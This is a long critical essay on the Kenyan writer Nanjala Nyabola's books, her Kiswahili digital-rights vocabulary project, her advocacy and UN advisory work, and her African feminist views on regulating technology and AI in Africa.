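Nyabola's favourite example of Kenyans using the internet well is radical feminists. She argues that the political system had captured the established women's organisations, and cites the leader of the largest, Maendeleo ya Wanawake, who said on television that she left her feminism at her front door and became a wife and mother. Women who rejected that idea had almost no place in the press, and lesbians had none, so they found each other online.

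We Are 52% began as a hashtag about representation. Kenya's constitution allows no more than two-thirds of any elected or appointed public body to be of the same gender, and Parliament has never complied. The campaigners posted online, held meetings and lobbied the state. Nyabola thinks they shifted the argument from asking men for an extra seat as a favour to demanding what 52% of the population was owed. The name works better as a slogan than as a legal claim, since the constitution guarantees women only a third of the seats.

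The meetings matter to her theory because a campaign with no offline part can produce nothing but noise. "A hashtag is no more a movement than a pencil was", she writes in a passage Duncan Green quotes in his Oxfam review. We Are 52% organised both online and offline and still did not get the law enforced. In 2020 the chief justice advised the president to dissolve Parliament for failing to comply, but nothing happened. Online organising did more for individuals. Nyabola describes three cases of violence against women in remote areas. Social media publicised the cases and, in Dionne's summary, put the victims in touch with help.

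Nyabola developed the subject in "Kenyan Feminisms in the Digital Age", an article in *Women's Studies Quarterly* in 2018. The same year she and the political scientist Marie-Emmanuelle Pommerolle published *Where Women Are*, an edited collection on gender in the 2017 elections. Kenyans elected their first three women governors in those elections, yet women still held less than a quarter of the seats in the National Assembly. The collection complements the book on digital politics because it is about candidates, who have to get through party nominations, fundraising and physical intimidation, where hashtag campaigns are of limited use.

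### How reviewers took the first book

Reviewers liked the writing and the detail. DeSouza called the book a must-read for anyone writing about Kenya, and Green singled out the chapter on women's activism. In Germany, Eric Otieno Sumba reviewed it alongside works by the theorists Achille Mbembe and Partha Chatterjee. His essay, *Die euro-nordatlantische Demokratiekrise als Kehrseite der Krise postkolonialer Selbstbestimmung*, links the West's crisis of democracy to the one in postcolonial states.

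The most damaging criticism concerns the choice of platform. Nyabola concentrates on Twitter because its conversations are public, but Green gives it only 1 million Kenyan users, against 7.1 million for Facebook and 12 million for WhatsApp. She acknowledges that the Twitter users are mostly urban and educated. DeSouza wanted a systematic comparison of the platforms and more about the "super users" with large followings who steer the discussion. Without this evidence, it is hard to tell whether Nyabola found a new public or a newly visible part of the middle class. Her suggestion that these platforms are blind to ethnicity is also doubtful, because she writes elsewhere that social media has both reinforced and undermined ethnic identities.

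The *Daily Nation*'s reviewer, who teaches literature at the University of Nairobi, found the book very optimistic. He thought it gave no concrete answer to its own question of why people who speak so freely online still live under such an undemocratic system. This is a little unfair, since she answers that the people in power profit from the system, though she doesn't say what would make them give it up. She was also less hopeful than he supposed; asked in 2019 whether she was optimistic, she told IDS that she was "apprehensive".

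### The protests of 2024

Six years after the book was published, young Kenyans put its thesis to a harder test. In June 2024 they organised on X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and WhatsApp against a bill that would have raised taxes, and many called themselves tribeless and leaderless. On 25 June Parliament passed the bill, protesters broke into the building and police shot people dead. President William Ruto abandoned the bill the next day. This was a far bigger concession than any online campaign in the book had won, and the street protests were a major reason for it.

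The state then acted against its critics. Human rights groups documented dozens of abductions. In October 2025 Ruto signed amendments to the cybercrime law that widened the power to block websites, though the High Court soon suspended the provisions on online harassment. Nyabola had already complained in the book that officials used the original 2018 law largely to threaten bloggers.

This closely matches the push and pull she described, and the cooperation across ethnic lines supports one of her more hopeful claims. Her guess about shutdowns has held up less well. In 2019 she suspected that Kenya had avoided one because so many public services depended on the internet. But connections failed across much of the country on the day protesters entered Parliament. Operators blamed undersea cables, but many Kenyans did not believe them. The authorities have since blocked the messaging app Telegram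 during school examinations. Dependence on the internet may make a long general shutdown too disruptive, but a government can still block individual apps.

### Travel and the pandemic

*Travelling While Black* (2020) returns to an older subject of Nyabola's, movement across borders. Its essays describe her experience as a Black African woman in a world where guidebooks and visa rules are mostly written with other people in mind, and connect her own journeys with those of refugees. Her method is clear in the essay on Haiti, where she begins with her own mistaken fear of the country and then asks who taught it to her. According to her publisher, Hurst, the book was shortlisted for the Stanford Dolman Travel Book of the Year.

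She used the same personal method in *Strange and Difficult Times*, a chronicle of COVID-19 as seen from Nairobi. The book is usually dated 2022, although Brittle Paper, a website on African literature, gives its publication date as February 2023. The title comes from the greeting Nyabola used in her emails during the pandemic because she did not want to pretend that work was normal. She told Brittle Paper that she had grown up during the HIV/AIDS epidemic and feared that the world would again rush Africans into forgetting. Historians know little about how Africans lived through the 1918 influenza, and she wanted to leave a record before the same thing happened with COVID-19.

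Nyabola mainly criticizes the foreign press for saying Africa had been "lucky". She writes that she saw communities improvising and looking after each other, often more readily than people in the West did. She distinguishes African people from African governments, and does not excuse the corruption or the violence of the Kenyan police. Her testimony is valuable and corrects reports that covered only governments. But one person's observations from Nairobi cannot show why death rates differed, because they do not separate the effect of mutual aid from other causes, such as a young population.

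Brittle Paper praised the book for its sharp examination of Western failures in the pandemic. Nyabola defends anecdote as a research method, especially for African women, because readers still take white men's experience as the default. She also cares about how the prose sounds, and wrote the book while playing "Kaung'a Yachee" by the Muungano National Choir over and over. She wanted the book's layers to work like the parts of a choir.

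Nyabola also rode across Kenya on a motorcycle early in the pandemic. When Brittle Paper asked about the trip, she said readers would have to wait for the book about it, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

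## Digital rights work, United Nations advice and views on AI, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 the Kenyan government announced a digital identity scheme called Huduma Namba, or "service number". Everyone over the age of six had thirty days to register at the local chief's office, and officials threatened to refuse passports and birth certificates to people who did not. Nyabola campaigned against the scheme but repeatedly lacked the Kiswahili words she needed. *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues, 2023) includes a talk from March 2022 in which she recalled using the English word "privacy" when telling people "ni muhimu sana kulinda privacy yako" ("it is very important to protect your privacy").

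The Nubian Rights Forum, which speaks for a minority that had long struggled to get identity cards, challenged the scheme in court along with other groups. Kenya passed a data protection law during the case, and the High Court held that registration could not continue without better safeguards. But Nyabola felt that only a small circle of specialists had joined the debate. In Jovanovic Padejski's *Breaking the Language Barrier on Digital Rights in Africa*, an interview that Stanford published in July 2021, she remembered thinking, "Where is everyone?" She suspected that language explained much of the silence. The government could give its scheme a catchy Kiswahili name, but people who spoke little English had no ready way to discuss how it might affect their rights.

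### Fifty-two words

In December 2020 a grant from Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab let her step back from campaigning and work on the vocabulary. She chose 52 terms that kept coming up in Kenyan digital policy and recruited Kiswahili scholars from Kenya and Tanzania to translate them. Kimani Njogu, a leading Kiswahili linguist, ran online workshops over a year, according to the business news site Quartz. The group defined each term in English, then either adapted the English word or came up with a Kiswahili one. Speakers of three regional dialects and of Sheng took part, and the Sheng speakers helped keep the scholars to words that young people might use.

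"Algorithm" became *alogaridhimu*. This kind of borrowing is called *utohozi* in Kiswahili, which Nyabola cheerfully translates as "stealing". The borrower changes the foreign word in a few places so that it sounds Kiswahili but stays familiar. For "surveillance", Nyabola said the group started from an existing word, *kudoea* (to covet), because someone who spies on you covets your information. The published list gives the result as *udukizi*. Artificial intelligence is *akili unde*, in which *akili* means mind or intelligence.

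Chimerah, Juma and colleagues (2023), in *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali*, define every term in both Kiswahili and English, which makes their lexicon more useful than a list of equivalents. They distinguish *faragha data* (data privacy), which is about how an organisation handles and shares information, from *ulinzi data* (data protection), the legal controls on who may read or use it. Opponents of Huduma Namba needed both ideas. The entry on algorithmic bias mentions software that translates gender-neutral pronouns as masculine, an error Kiswahili speakers are likely to encounter because their pronouns do not mark gender. The editing is uneven, and the English heading for *hifadhidata* (database) is wrongly given as "Dataset".

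In her talk, Nyabola said that Kiswahili had no translation for "privacy" before the project. She overstated this a little, since *faragha* already meant privacy or seclusion, but campaigners had no accepted way of applying it to data.

She put the terms on a pack of playing cards, with English on one side and Kiswahili on the other, and gave the packs away. The project also had a teaching manual. In *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, Nyabola (2024) reports that 54 teachers attended workshops in Kenya and that Amnesty Kenya took over parts of the project for its work in schools. A lack of money prevented workshops in Tanzania. The Kiswahili Digital Rights Project's *Digital Rights Projects* explains that she also started a prize for science fiction in Kiswahili, with $1,000 for the winner, and encouraged entrants to use the new vocabulary.

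Nyabola had less success with newspapers. *Taifa Leo*, Kenya's main Kiswahili daily, published her opinion piece about political parties that had registered people as members without their consent. The paper then stopped replying to her, although she had offered to write for free. She thinks powerful people benefit from keeping Kiswahili speakers ignorant of such issues. The paper's silence is weak evidence for that, and she admits she does not know why it stopped replying.

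### What a vocabulary can change

Her 2024 paper sets out the political theory behind the project. Kiswahili is an official language of Kenya, but the government writes its digital policy in English, and Nyabola found no Kiswahili version of the main government websites or the data protection law. Fewer than one in five Kenyans owned a computer, according to the survey she cites, yet the tax site required one. So someone who lacks a computer and reads little English has to travel to a cybercafé and pay an attendant to fill in the forms. Nyabola calls this a tax on the poor. Writing policy in English also leaves the state as the only authority on what the law means, because people "cannot organize to defend rights that they do not understand".

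She calls this pattern "coloniality", meaning that colonial power relations outlast colonial administration. She takes the idea from the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel and combines it with the novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o's argument that colonisers imposed their languages as a method of control. In her view, Kenyan governments have promised "development" since the 1980s without saying what a developed Kenya would look like, and digital technology is the latest thing they expect to deliver it. Governments that base policy on that promise value citizens for the data they supply and give low priority to translating their rights.

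Nyabola's best example of the alternative is the mobile money service M-Pesa. Kenyans can use their SIM cards in Kiswahili, and mobile money has spread throughout the country. But M-Pesa was also cheap and worked on basic phones, and she does not separate the effect of language from these advantages.

Her comparison with Tanzania counts against a strong version of the argument. Tanzanian institutions have done far more to keep Kiswahili up to date and have translated many technical terms. Yet Kenya, where activists argued largely in English, moved first on data protection, and Tanzania passed a law only in November 2022. Kenyan activists won in court without a developed Kiswahili vocabulary, and Nyabola attributes the country's lead partly to the number of legal challenges there. This suggests that vocabulary matters most after a court victory, when people who were not in court have to recognise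 a violation and complain about it.

Translated terms can also be hard to understand. Nyabola cites a 2018 study by Rachael Odhiambo and Maurice Mars on Kenyan patients and telemedicine as evidence that untranslated terms cause harm. Its title, however, refers to patients' understanding of terms "when translated into Kiswahili", so a new word may confuse people as much as the English one until they have heard it often. This makes the cards and the teacher training at least as important as the lexicon. There are no figures on how many people use the 52 terms, and there is already an alternative to *akili unde* in *akili mnemba*, roughly "virtual intelligence".

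Another difficulty is which dialect of Kiswahili to use. Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan AI researcher who spoke at the same event as Nyabola, explained that missionaries had chosen one dialect, Kiunguja, as the standard without consulting the Swahili people. Schools still tell native speakers that the way they talk at home is wrong. Nyabola (2024), in *Citizenship, language and digital rights*, concedes that Kiswahili has its own history of dominating other languages in the region. She defends it as a starting point because translating into related African languages is easier from Kiswahili than from English.

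Siminyu was working on Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project to collect recordings for training speech recognition. It had 655 hours of Kiswahili at the time. Nyabola warned in her talk that treating language as a technical problem would keep leaving people behind. She is right that people will not learn what informed consent is from better software. But a farmer who cannot read may get more from a phone that recognizes her speech than from a pack of cards. She also needs to understand the concepts if she is to object to what the phone records.

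### Advox and the Unfreedom Monitor

In August 2021, with the Kiswahili project still under way, Nyabola became director of Advox, the digital rights project of Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators. She oversaw the network's reporting and research on online free expression, along with its activism and advocacy. She had mostly written about Kenya until then, and the job covered work on governments around the world.

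Under Nyabola, Advox launched the Unfreedom Monitor, a study of digital authoritarianism, which it describes as the growing use of digital communications technology "to advance authoritarian governance". Its researchers examined Brazil, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Morocco, Myanmar, Russia, Sudan, Tanzania, Turkey and Zimbabwe. These countries include Brazil and India, where voters can remove a government, as well as Myanmar, where the army had seized power in 2021. Elected governments can therefore practise digital authoritarianism too, which fits what Nyabola had seen in Kenya.

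The researchers organised the work around data governance, speech, access and information. Nyabola's draft paper *Citizenship, Language and Digital Rights* (2021), from the month she took the job, gives an example that involves at least three of these. During Tanzania's 2020 election, the government shut down social media to stop the opposition organising online, which cut off access, silenced speech and kept information from voters.

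The project's first aim was to develop a method that researchers could use in very different countries. Researchers can use the eleven cases to identify which techniques governments share, but not to estimate how common digital authoritarianism is worldwide, because Advox picked the countries.

Nyabola was still director in March 2022. It is unclear when she left.

### The UN advisory board

That month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed her to a twelve-member advisory board on multilateralism, or cooperation among many states through shared rules and institutions. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it. Most of the others had run governments, banks or large organisations, so an independent writer was an unusual choice.

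Guterres had published a plan for reforming international cooperation in 2021. The United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* asked the members to turn it into concrete suggestions on subjects including climate, finance, peace and the digital space. Their non-binding recommendations were meant to inform governments at a Summit of the Future, which the UN had proposed for 2023 and held in September 2024.

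The board's 2023 report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, calls for six "shifts" in global governance, which the United Nations University's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023) lists. One is a fair move to digital technology that "unlocks the value of data" while protecting people from harm online. None of the six headings mentions AI, though the last covers "emerging transnational risks", which could include it.

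Staff at the university drafted the report for the board, and there is no public record of what Nyabola contributed. It would be surprising if she chose the phrase about unlocking the value of data, because in her 2024 paper she accuses Kenya of treating its citizens primarily as sources of data and wants policymakers to consider first how digitalisation affects people's lives.

### An African feminist approach to regulation

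Nyabola has since been working on a philosophy that could support such a policy. By August 2025 she had spent three years developing an African feminist approach to regulating digital technology, according to Wale Lawal, who interviewed her for the Nigerian magazine The Republic (2025). African feminism is a body of thought that starts from African women's experience.

Nyabola (2026) states the argument most directly in a book chapter about social media, *Can African Feminist Philosophy Inform a Holistic Multilateral Approach*. Her premise is that every set of rules rests on a philosophy, even if the people who write the rules never name it. She reviews how African countries regulate social media and concludes that their governments put the survival of the "Westphalian" state, the sovereign territorial state on the European model, ahead of the wellbeing of African people. She thinks regulating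 African societies on Western foundations creates contradictions, and offers African feminism as a way to resolve them.

Good evidence supports the charge against governments. Tanzania's shutdown protected the ruling party, and Kenyan officials used the cybercrime law against bloggers. Kenya's data protection law is a partial exception. Nyabola considers it late and inadequate, but activists demanded it and it gives people some protection against the state. An African government can pass a law that limits its own power if it faces enough pressure from outside.

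Other African feminists are doing similar work. The University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025) describes a discussion whose participants presented African feminism as a method for rethinking politics and knowledge. They asked why African societies appear in technology plans mostly as markets, datasets or pools of labour. On this view, a feminist regulator might begin with the abuse that drives women offline, whereas a government worried about its survival might begin with rumours that could cause unrest.

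But starting from harm to women does not decide who should have the power to act on it. Kenya's 2025 cybercrime amendments, for example, dealt with both online harassment and the blocking of websites. A government can use a law against harassment to silence its critics, whatever philosophy inspired it. International rules have a similar problem, because governments negotiate them, and Nyabola complains that those governments put their own survival first. African feminists would need a way to make them accept a rule that weakens their control, such as independent courts or a formal role for women's organisations in the talks.

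### AI and leapfrogging

Nyabola makes a related argument about AI. She told The Republic that people treat leapfrogging, the idea that poorer countries can skip stages of development by adopting new technology, as a "magic wand". They talk as if technology fixes things in Africa by itself, and leave out what Africans do with it, "for good or for bad".

Nyabola gives the example of water, which data centres use in large amounts for cooling. She asks her readers to imagine that a woman who has to walk 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water gets the job of designing an AI system. For such a designer, she says, "water is not going to be an afterthought". The designer would think about it at the outset instead of waiting until the product was popular.

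This is a good argument about who gets to design things, because engineers who have never gone without water can easily treat it as someone else's responsibility. It is weaker on who is harmed. Lawal writes that rural African women carry the heaviest burden of AI's environmental effects, but most data centres are outside Africa and draw on local water supplies. African women may suffer more through climate change, to which AI's electricity use contributes, but that is a different problem from the use of water for cooling. A designer who had walked to fetch water might also decide that AI was worth some of it if it could predict droughts.

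African governments are more hopeful. The African Union's continental AI strategy presents AI as a way to bypass traditional industrialisation, according to Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026), which objects that this account hides debt and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Thiga (2026) explains in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* that Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown systems.

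Nyabola's complaint about missing agency applies much better to the "magic wand" version of leapfrogging than to that of Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, whose plan depends on what Kenyans do. In *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future*, Del Monaco, Thigo and Massally (2026) ask how AI could let African countries leapfrog older paths to development, but they also want new kinds of partnership so that ordinary people benefit. In August 2026 Thigo said that Kenya's greatest opportunity was its talent and that skilled people had to go on and build things. allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026) reports that he also told workers to prepare for job losses.

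It still leaves the question of who controls the tools. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, an AI development programme and the Italian computing consortium Cineca offered 1.5 million hours of processor time to 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). If they shared it equally, each could run one AI chip for about sixteen months. The support was for useful work on climate, food security and voice AI in local languages, and Africans would do the building. But it came under Italy's Mattei Plan for Africa, and a later Italian government could choose not to renew it. A system can also work in an African language without being under African control, and this limit applies to Nyabola's hopes for Kiswahili too.

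M-Pesa complicates Nyabola's position more than any forecast about AI does. It let Kenyans skip the bank branch, and her 2024 paper treats it as a success. But Kenya later held the election she called a flop. Technology can make up for a missing service and still leave people with the same politicians. Her criticism is therefore much stronger against promises that AI will transform a whole society than against narrower aims, such as a better weather forecast.

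Google is offering such forecasts. *Africa's AI Opportunity* (Murito, 2026) lists more accurate weather prediction among the problems the company's African teams are working on. Murito, Google's head of government affairs for the region, has a product to promote, but farmers could still benefit. Delay would also do harm, including to some of the rural women Nyabola wants designers to think about.

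In the 2021 interview, Nyabola called for public funding for African technology, on the model of the university grants behind Silicon Valley, so that developers could make what Africans want instead of what foreign investors will pay for. Okumu (2025), in *Africa should stop chasing frontier AI*, is more optimistic at the outset but reaches a similar view, arguing that Africa cannot match the spending of the leading laboratories and should build AI for practical local problems. Both would probably support a public project on crop disease or speech recognition. Nyabola does not say what a government with little money should do before such projects exist, when the system that works today runs on a foreign company's servers.
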